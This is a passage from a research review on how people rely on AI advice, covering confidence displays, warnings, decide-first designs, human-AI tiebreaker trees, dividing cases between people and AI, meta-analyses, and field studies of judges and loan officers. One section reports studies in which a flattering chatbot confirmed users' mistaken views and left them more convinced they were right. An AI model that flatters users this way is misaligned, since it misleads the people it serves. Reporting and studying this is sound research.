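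Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. People could also choose "do more research" without penalty, which made it easy to reject advice they weren't sure about. They accepted wrong advice much less often than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the different questions and response options could account for much of that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis by one of the researchers, reprints this experiment, so its results on reliance are not independent confirmation.

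The documents had no information about who wrote them, and some participants complained about this. Others took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A source can therefore mislead people in the same way as an explanation if they judge it by how authoritative it looks.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is quick to read, but it is useful only if it is lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Ideally the figure is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 80% of the answers an AI gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

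A good confidence figure can show where an AI is more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues' AI had poorly calibrated raw confidence scores, so they corrected them before the experiment. They then split the 50 reviews for each task in half by the AI's confidence. The AI was wrong on one of the 25 reviews where its confidence was higher, compared with seven of the 25 where it was lower.

Suppose a person accepts the AI's verdict on the first 25 reviews, where it is right on 24, and judges the other 25 alone. If they are right on 82% of those, which was people's unaided accuracy on beer reviews, they will get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 right out of 50, or 89%. That beats both the AI alone (84%) and the person alone (82%). People who saw the confidence figure also happened to score 89%. If the figure had no relation to accuracy, the same strategy would produce 21 + 20.5 = 41.5 right answers, or 83%.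 The example is a little optimistic, because people are probably less accurate than usual on reviews that are difficult for the AI.

Some participants worked roughly this way. One said they followed the AI whenever its confidence was above 85%. But everyone who had the AI saw its confidence, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the figure contributed to their success. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who didn't. Seeing the figure made people follow the AI more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate. Doubting the AI helps only if the person does better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure.

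People also respond to confidence figures that don't predict whether the AI is right. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on half the claims whether its certainty was high or low, but participants used its verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The claims differed, which may explain part of the gap, but many people seem to have trusted the certainty figure.

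The number was also hard to interpret. The AI labeled the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the claim was probably true. But the researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probabilities were split between "true" and "false", so a low figure meant that the two probabilities were close, not that the verdict was probably wrong.

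In 2024 Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and mostly didn't notice that its confidence figures were off. Telling people that the figures were poorly calibrated made them distrust the AI more but did not improve their decisions.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began uncertain answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

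The phrase therefore seems to do more than make people accept fewer answers overall. But in real use, that depends on whether the model expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. A model that expressed doubt at random would only make people reject more answers, both right and wrong. Also in 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that language models rarely expressed uncertainty unless asked to. When the models they tested were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Newer models may be better calibrated.

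### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

The simplest measure is to tell people in advance that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It was wrong on ten samples with a particular mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right on the other 50.

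| | What people learned about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | It can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
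| | No warning | 35% |
| | Warned, but worked without the AI | 4% |

In the first experiment, people who were told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who were told nothing about accuracy, though the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Telling people that 80% were correct gives the same information, and the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors rather than accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak.

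The same general warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third. Vicente and Matute see a benefit later in the third experiment, when everyone classified samples without the AI, but their results are not good evidence that the warning helped. On the type of sample that the AI had got wrong, people who had used it without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group was reliably worse than the group that had never used the AI, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups could have been due to chance.

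Where warnings reduced errors, they did not make people less accurate on the samples that the AI got right. This is weak evidence that warnings help people tell good advice from bad, because people could see the right answer for themselves and would have agreed with correct advice even if they ignored the AI completely. On a task that people find difficult, a warning might lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

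The experiments also suggest that people's main problem was recognizing when the AI was wrong, rather than estimating how often. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong on 16.7% of samples. People who had received no information about its accuracy estimated the error rate at 22.3%, which was closer than either other group's estimate, but they still followed more of its wrong advice than the other groups did.

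### Fluency, flattery and a humanlike manner

Unlike older advisory systems, chatbots write well, tend to agree with their users and often sound like people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these features encourage overreliance because users mistake polish for accuracy. They present this as a position, not as a finding from their own experiment. Most evidence about chatbots' manner comes from what people say about chatbots, and few experiments have measured whether that manner changes how often people accept wrong advice.

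The best evidence concerns how much a chatbot writes. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. Kim and colleagues measured decisions in their experiment with Theta, and found that people accepted more wrong answers when they read a paragraph than when they read only "yes" or "no". But the paragraph contained facts and arguments as well as fluent prose. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same facts in polished and clumsy versions.

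Asking a chatbot follow-up questions may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in nine of those. The researchers then had everyone try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer or say why it might be wrong. People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that questioning a chatbot is a poor substitute for checking its answer elsewhere.

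Flattery is harder to study because experiments that count only changes of mind miss cases where a chatbot confirms a user's mistake. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues studied flattery in personal advice, where there is often no agreed right answer. People who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI was less agreeable. They also rated the flattering responses more highly. The changes were in stated beliefs and intentions, but the higher ratings suggest that users won't necessarily avoid an AI that misleads them in this way.

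There is less evidence that a conversational style alone makes people rely on an AI. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 134 industrial decision-makers found the work less demanding with a chatbot than with a dashboard, but neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions, and they did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions. Sounding like a person may even help when a chatbot is unsure, since "I'm not sure" had a clearer effect than "It's not clear".

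### What makes an error easy to see

The displays that improve discernment look different when the AI is wrong, and people can notice the difference without much work. In the maze studies, a highlighted path ran through a wall only if the AI had made a mistake. Theta's sources usually contradicted its answer only when the answer was wrong, although people needed about a minute to check. A calibrated confidence figure takes a second to read but shows only how likely an error is, so people still have to solve the problem themselves.

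Highlighted words and fluent paragraphs usually lack this property. An AI that misreads a review can still highlight words that support its verdict, and ChatGPT's justifications for wrong answers were as convincing as those for right ones. More detail of this kind gives people more to read but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation would be more useful if it pointed to something people could check quickly, such as the sentence in a document that the answer depends on.

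People can miss even an obvious error if they don't look for it. The population figures for Brazil and South America were in the same paragraph as Theta's answer, so people could compare them without clicking on anything. The AI's errors on the tissue samples were even easier to spot. In the third experiment, people working alone almost never misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong, but with the AI's label above the picture they did so about a third of the time, whether or not they had read a warning. They already had all the information they needed, so another explanation would probably not have helped, but having to classify the sample before seeing the label might have.

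## Whether the order of judgements and the division of work improve decisions

Someone who has to classify a tissue sample before seeing the AI's label must at least look at the sample. Several designs build on this idea, and some keep the person and the AI apart altogether. Take a dermatologist who has to say whether a photographed mole is cancerous. Her clinic could arrange the work in five ways:

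| Process | Steps |
|---|---|
| AI-first advice | She sees the photograph and the AI's verdict together, then decides. |
| Human-first advice | She records a diagnosis, sees the AI's verdict, then keeps or changes her answer. |
| Advice on request or after a delay | She sees the photograph alone, and gets the verdict only if she asks or waits. |
| Independent judgements | She and the AI judge separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. |
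| Divided cases | The AI decides some cases alone and she decides the others. |

The last four all limit the AI's influence on her judgement, but they can also stop her from using advice that is right.

### Making people think first

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can use advice, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on AI advice. They had 199 people choose ingredients to replace in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates, and tried three forcing designs:

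- People decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it.
- People had to wait before the suggestion appeared.

In the comparison conditions, people either saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately or got no AI help. Taken together, the three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the immediate explanations. Kokje and colleagues later pointed out that the pooled result doesn't show which design accounted for most of the reduction.

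People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for anyone who chooses software by asking users what they like. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thought. Others can easily get around them by typing a careless first answer, or not thinking about the question during the wait, and then copying the AI.

Forcing doesn't always work, even on serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who dislike effortful thought. The paper also describes a study in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the whole solution reduced it more. This fits the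 maze studies, in which people caught more errors when the display made checking easier.

Asking people for a first answer can also make them less likely to accept good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded provisional findings first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

### Matching faces

*AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested giving advice later, with a much more accurate AI. Participants judged whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and the best-performing participants earned a bonus.

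In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict with half of the pairs and could request it for the other half. They requested it 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both halves. When they had to ask, they missed some of the AI's right answers but also avoided some of its wrong ones. People agreed with the AI more when they had asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically. But they presumably asked about the pairs that puzzled them, so this doesn't show that asking made them trust the AI more.

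In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could also request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less and were less accurate. They probably already doubted the verdict before they asked for the score.

The third experiment was a true human-first test. Its 86 participants worked without AI on one block of pairs and saw the verdict alongside the faces on another. On the remaining block, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The published percentages imply the following results for every 1,000 pairs in that last block:

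| First answer and AI's verdict | Pairs | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 827 | No advice appeared |
| Person wrong, AI right | 98 | 58 switched to the right answer, 40 didn't |
| Person right, AI wrong | 56 | 47 kept the right answer, 9 gave it up |
| Both wrong | 19 | No advice appeared |

People who answered before seeing the AI's verdict were right on 883 pairs at first and about 932 after seeing it. The AI alone was right on 925. When the AI contradicted them, they switched 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong, so they had some idea of when to switch. But when people saw the verdict from the start, they were right on about 923 pairs, and the difference from 932 could be due to chance.

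Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The final answers in this experiment suggest the opposite. When people answered first, they rejected the AI's correct verdict on 40 pairs in 1,000, compared with 56 when they saw it immediately. They gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 28 pairs, compared with 21. The researchers count only 9 of those 28 pairs as overreliance. On the other 19, the person had already made the AI's mistake and no advice appeared, so nobody accepted any. Those final answers were still wrong, however, and a border guard who wrongly matched a traveller to a passport would let them through whether or not the AI had advised it.

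Any design that ends the decision process when the person and the AI agree works well if they make different mistakes, but badly if they make the same ones.

### Two separate judgements and a tiebreaker

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) removes advice from the process. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and that person's answer is final, so the AI is overruled only when two people independently contradict it.

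Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

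These add up to 82.6%, which is better than any of the three alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so the tree needs 1.38 human judgements per case on average. A majority vote among three such people would be right 78.4% of the time and would need an average of 2.42 judgements per case, even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed.

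The tree would not beat a much better AI. When two people who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of cases. If the AI is right more often than that, letting two people overrule it adds more errors than it corrects.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Errors are rarely independent. A blurred photograph or an unusual mole can mislead the doctor, her colleague and the AI together. Researchers often measure this overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 when they always agree. With a kappa of 0.3 between the two people, and also between the first person and the AI, the formulas in Berger and colleagues' paper give these results for 1,000 cases:

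| | Independent errors | Shared errors (kappa 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 560 | 617 |
| First person and AI both wrong | 60 | 117 |
| They disagree, second person right | 266 | 155 |
| They disagree, second person wrong | 114 | 111 |
| Right final answers | 826 | 772 |
| Human judgements needed | 1,380 | 1,266 |

Accuracy falls to 77.2%, below the AI's 80%. Most of the drop occurs because the first person and the AI are both wrong on almost twice as many cases, and these cases never reach the second person. The second person is also right in only 58% of disagreements, instead of 70%, because the two people tend to get the same cases wrong.

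The real data resemble the right-hand column. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on world events, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. In all six, the tree beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it did worse than the AI alone.

In five of the six datasets, people's errors overlapped more with other people's errors than with the AI's. An AI can therefore give a more useful second opinion than another person, even if it is no more accurate.

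The tree also lets an organisation choose which mistakes to avoid. If the AI labels a mole cancerous on weak evidence, the tree will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, which may suit a screening programme. An investor who fears bad deals more than missed ones could set the AI to label a deal good only on strong evidence.

### The tree against ordinary advice

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, compared the tree with AI advice on ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements. The datasets covered skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest, bowel lesions, news headlines and online reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled analysis.

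The advantage came from how people handled disagreement:

| | Person who receives advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ends up with the AI's answer when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their own answers, which protected them from the AI's errors but made them miss most of its corrections. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend. In a typical 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. By the percentages above, a person with advice would be right in roughly 17 or 18 of those 34 cases, and a tiebreaker would be right in roughly 21.

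Always following the AI would also get 21 right, without a second person. So on these averages the tree does about as well as the AI alone, and it beats advice mainly because the final decision follows the AI more often. The tree beat the AI in some datasets. Still, its main benefit may be keeping people in charge of decisions without losing much of the AI's accuracy.

How well the tree works depends heavily on the tiebreaker's ability. People paired with a tiebreaker of middling or high ability did better than they did with AI advice, but those paired with a weak one did worse. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior doctors to settle disagreements.

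They also compared the tree with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations. The tree did better than 11, about as well as two and worse than three. All three worse results came from judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's judgement was barely better than chance. The 11 better results overstate the tree's advantage, because three of the largest came from versions of the hotel task that showed people highlighted words or example reviews but never the AI's verdict.

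In both papers, the researchers built the trees afterwards from answers that people had given separately. None of the participants knew that their answer might settle a dispute, or that a colleague might correct it. In a real clinic, the results could change because the first doctor might take less care, expecting someone else to catch the mistakes, or because the second would know that the case was disputed.

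### Deciding who gets which case

If people handle confident AI advice badly, an organisation could let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out which cases should go to each. To do this, they needed to know how often people who see the AI's estimate are right at each level of that estimate.

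First, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o gave a calibrated probability for each statement, so always following the AI when it gave a 57% chance that a statement was true would be right 57% of the time. People who saw that figure were right about 64% of the time, because they could look things up. But when the figure was 81%, people were right only about 79% of the time, so they would have done better to always follow the AI.

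The rule that follows is simple. The AI decides when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the cases in between. The researchers then tested this rule and several alternatives on about 2,000 new people:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
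| The AI | 73.3% | None |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI gave better results than advising people on every case. It also took less than half the time, averaged over all statements, including those that nobody read. After the AI took the cases it was confident about, its estimates on the rest were uncertain and gave people little information. Showing people those estimates added only 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain.

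People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in Agarwal's earlier experiment showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but are wary of outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

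The case for dividing the work weakens as the AI improves. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the same statements with web access, and it was right on 86.4% by itself. They predict that the best division would still send people about 14% of the statements but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Having people decide every case with Sol's estimates would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The forecasts may also understate Sol's lead, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors that were checked involved wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

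Any such division depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, nobody will look at the case, even if a person would easily have spotted the mistake. An organisation would have to keep checking a sample of the automated decisions, especially when the cases start to differ from those it used to set the cut-offs.

### Separate roles for radiologists and AI

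The eminent cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar have proposed something similar for radiology, where AI advice on the same X-ray had failed to improve radiologists' average performance. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes the three arrangements in their 2025 commentary:

- The AI starts, for example by collecting the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
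- The radiologist starts by interpreting the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- A triage system sends some scans to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both.

The first arrangement differs from AI-first advice because the AI does a separate job instead of giving the radiologist an answer to accept. It also supplies information that isn't in the scan, which is promising because patients' histories slightly helped the radiologists in the earlier experiment.

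A department could switch between arrangements. In Rajpurkar's example, a trauma centre lets the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but has the physician go first when teaching residents. The commentary proposes these arrangements but does not test them, and Rajpurkar co-founded a company that sells radiology AI. Separating the roles also does not remove the risk of overreliance, because a radiologist may accept an AI's summary of a patient's records as readily as a diagnosis, and an omission from a summary is harder to spot.

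### What the alternatives cost

The most obvious objection is the extra work. Human-first advice makes people consider a case twice, at least when the AI disagrees. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets. At the average rate of about 33%, a clinic would need 33 extra judgements per 100 cases to get four or five more right decisions than with ordinary advice, or roughly seven extra judgements per additional right decision. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a hotel review. In breast screening, European guidelines already recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so a tree could save work there.

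Disagreements also take time to settle. A hospital may have no second specialist on duty at night, and a pilot on a collision course can't wait for a second opinion. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, who study how AI alerts affect decisions, use the pilot as an example of when an AI should simply tell people what to do.

Responsibility is harder to divide than work. Berger and colleagues see it as an advantage of the tree that at least one person always supports the final decision. But suppose a dermatologist correctly calls a mole cancerous, the AI and a colleague disagree, and the patient goes home untreated. The dermatologist had no say in the outcome, and the colleague may never have met the patient. There would also be a record that a doctor had warned of cancer. Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly when an AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed, and they might react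 at least as strongly to a warning from a colleague. A clinic that uses a tree would need to decide beforehand who signs the decision and who tells the patient.

When cases are divided between people and AI, no person may have looked at the ones the AI decides. The European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many people would object to a machine deciding alone. Where a person must decide every case, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky find that showing the AI's estimate works best. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, was about as accurate as the exact figures (72.5% compared with 72.3%).

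The last objection is that a junior doctor who never sees the AI's answers can't learn from them, and one who sees only the cases the AI can't resolve gets little practice on ordinary ones. But advice can also hinder learning. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that, in colonoscopies done without AI, Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28% before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

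Poulidis and colleagues found a quicker version of this effect among about 300 chess players, 36 of them titled masters. At critical moments, an AI revealed the best move in some games and only flagged that the moment was critical in others. Both kinds of help were better than none. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but afterwards players took longer and made more mistakes, while those who got only the flag played better. For expert players, the flag gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move.

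The researchers think that chess players who received a move put in less effort and lost their train of thought. Another explanation is that a brilliant move can lead to a position the player didn't plan and doesn't understand. An employee who adopts an AI's strategy and then has to carry it out alone could have the same trouble.

A clinic can avoid some of this loss by changing when it reveals the AI's answer. The dermatologist could record her diagnosis, and the clinic could use the tree to decide the case. She would then see the AI's and her colleague's answers, along with the biopsy result when it arrives. Her judgement on that case would stay independent, and she could still learn from the advice before the next one.

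## Whether teams lose more by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice

Designs that stop people from copying an AI's mistakes can also make them reject some of its right answers, so anyone choosing a design needs to know which loss is greater. Early researchers on automation bias worried mostly about blind acceptance, such as pilots following faulty instructions. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that rejecting good advice is now the bigger danger, because many AI systems are more accurate than the people they advise, and those people make decisions worse by overriding them. The article calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it, and attributes it mainly to people's wish to contribute to decisions they are responsible for.

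Which mistake is more common depends partly on how often the AI is right, so the two error rates alone can't settle the dispute. In the car-price study, the AI was right on 75 of every 100 listings. People rejected right advice about 24 times per 100 listings and accepted wrong advice only about 14 times, even though the overreliance rate (56.2%) was higher than the underreliance rate (32.2%). Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot, by contrast, was wrong about half the time. Among people who consulted it in the first experiment, the wrong answers they accepted outnumbered the right answers they rejected by more than ten to one.

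Many experiments use error-prone AIs, which makes accepted errors more common than they would be with a better AI. If an AI is 95% accurate and a person rejects 10% of its right advice, the rejected right answers outnumber the accepted errors even if the person accepts every error.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

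In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor on generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, decided which were eligible and extracted the figures. The agents found 420 papers with 1,955 results that compared people using AI with people alone. Only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, could also be compared with the AI alone.

| Team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
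|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | – |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | – |

On average, both analyses found augmentation but not synergy, even though they drew on almost entirely different studies. The larger shortfall in 2026 isn't evidence that teams have got worse, because the margins of error overlap and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20.

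The average also depends heavily on which AIs researchers chose to test. The 2024 figure of −0.23 is about what one would expect if the person was stronger in three experiments out of ten and the AI in the other seven. One study in the 2024 analysis shows the contrast well, because it used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of display for different tasks:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
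|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same way of treating advice can produce a loss in one task and a gain in the other. Suppose people's errors are independent of the AI's, and when they disagree with it, they switch to its answer 60% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. They would then score about 72% on hotel reviews, slightly below the AI, and 85% on birds, better than people or the AI alone. The real scores were further apart, so people probably did judge the advice about birds better.

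In the 2026 analysis, teams did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. The 2024 analysis had found no detectable difference from either feature, although only three of its experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. The result for explanations does not show that they help people spot errors, because scores also rise when people more often follow an AI that outperforms them.

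These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested many features separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others. The results varied widely, and about 93% of that variation seems to reflect real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Gains over people working alone were larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that small studies with weaker results went unpublished.

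The AI agents may have made mistakes too. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked similar numbers themselves but call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

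### What a shortfall against the AI means

When a person accepts a wrong recommendation, the team makes the same mistake the AI would have made alone, so accepting wrong advice can't make a team less accurate than its AI. By the break-even condition, a team that scores below its AI in a two-option task must have rejected right advice more often than wrong advice. On the hotel reviews, where the AI scored 73% and the team 69%, people overruled four more right verdicts than wrong ones per 100 reviews.

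This doesn't necessarily hold with more than two options, because people can replace one wrong answer with another. The reasoning also doesn't apply to results such as writing quality or speed, which the meta-analyses include too.

Most of a team's mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, even when the team does worse than its AI because it rejected right advice. The hotel-review team got 31 of every 100 reviews wrong, while its AI got 27 wrong. If people corrected seven of the AI's errors, they must have accepted the other 20 and rejected 11 of its right answers. Those 11 rejections would explain why the team did worse than the AI, but catching more of the AI's errors could have gained the team up to 20 more right answers.

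If the team is compared with the person working alone, all of the loss comes from people giving up right answers for wrong advice. Someone who rejects right advice and sticks to a wrong answer does no worse than they would have without the AI.

| Team compared with | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | No loss, because the AI would make the same error | Loss |
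| The person alone | Loss if the person would have been right | No loss if the person would have been wrong anyway |
| A perfect score | Loss | Loss |

Much of the dispute comes from what the team is compared with. An organisation that could automate a decision should compare the team with the AI, while one deciding whether to give its staff an AI should compare the team with the staff working alone.

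### Judges and loan officers

The strongest field evidence against overriding algorithmic advice comes from the courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

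A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, not because she thinks it has misjudged the risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from other judges' decisions.

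Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

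The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar in its data, so the override rate is a poor measure of how good the overrides are. The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to matters such as mental health and substance abuse. The others were more easily swayed by irrelevant events, and detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

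Overrides did less damage in a study of lending. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined a Chinese company whose loan officers met applicants online for about half an hour before accepting or changing an AI's recommendation. The AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that the officers approved. Compared with following the AI, the officers' decisions reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent. But the median effect was close to zero, and the officers improved the result in 52% of cases.

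Officers added more value when their notes recorded details such as a borrower's suppliers or family support. They added less when they knew the borrower, had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were probably tired. The study covers only approved loans, so it omits good borrowers whom officers rejected against the AI's advice. In a microloan experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?* found that human involvement led to fewer defaults than machine-only decisions when people had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

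### Child protection workers

Social workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate seem to have overridden algorithms more successfully. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored each report from 1 to 20. It flagged the families at highest risk, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged family uninvestigated. A computer fault made some of the scores wrong, and the researchers later worked out the correct scores.

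Workers had 66% of all flagged families investigated, and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They therefore accepted more than half of the wrong flags and rejected less than 34% of the right ones. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they had almost 60% investigated if the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been good, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

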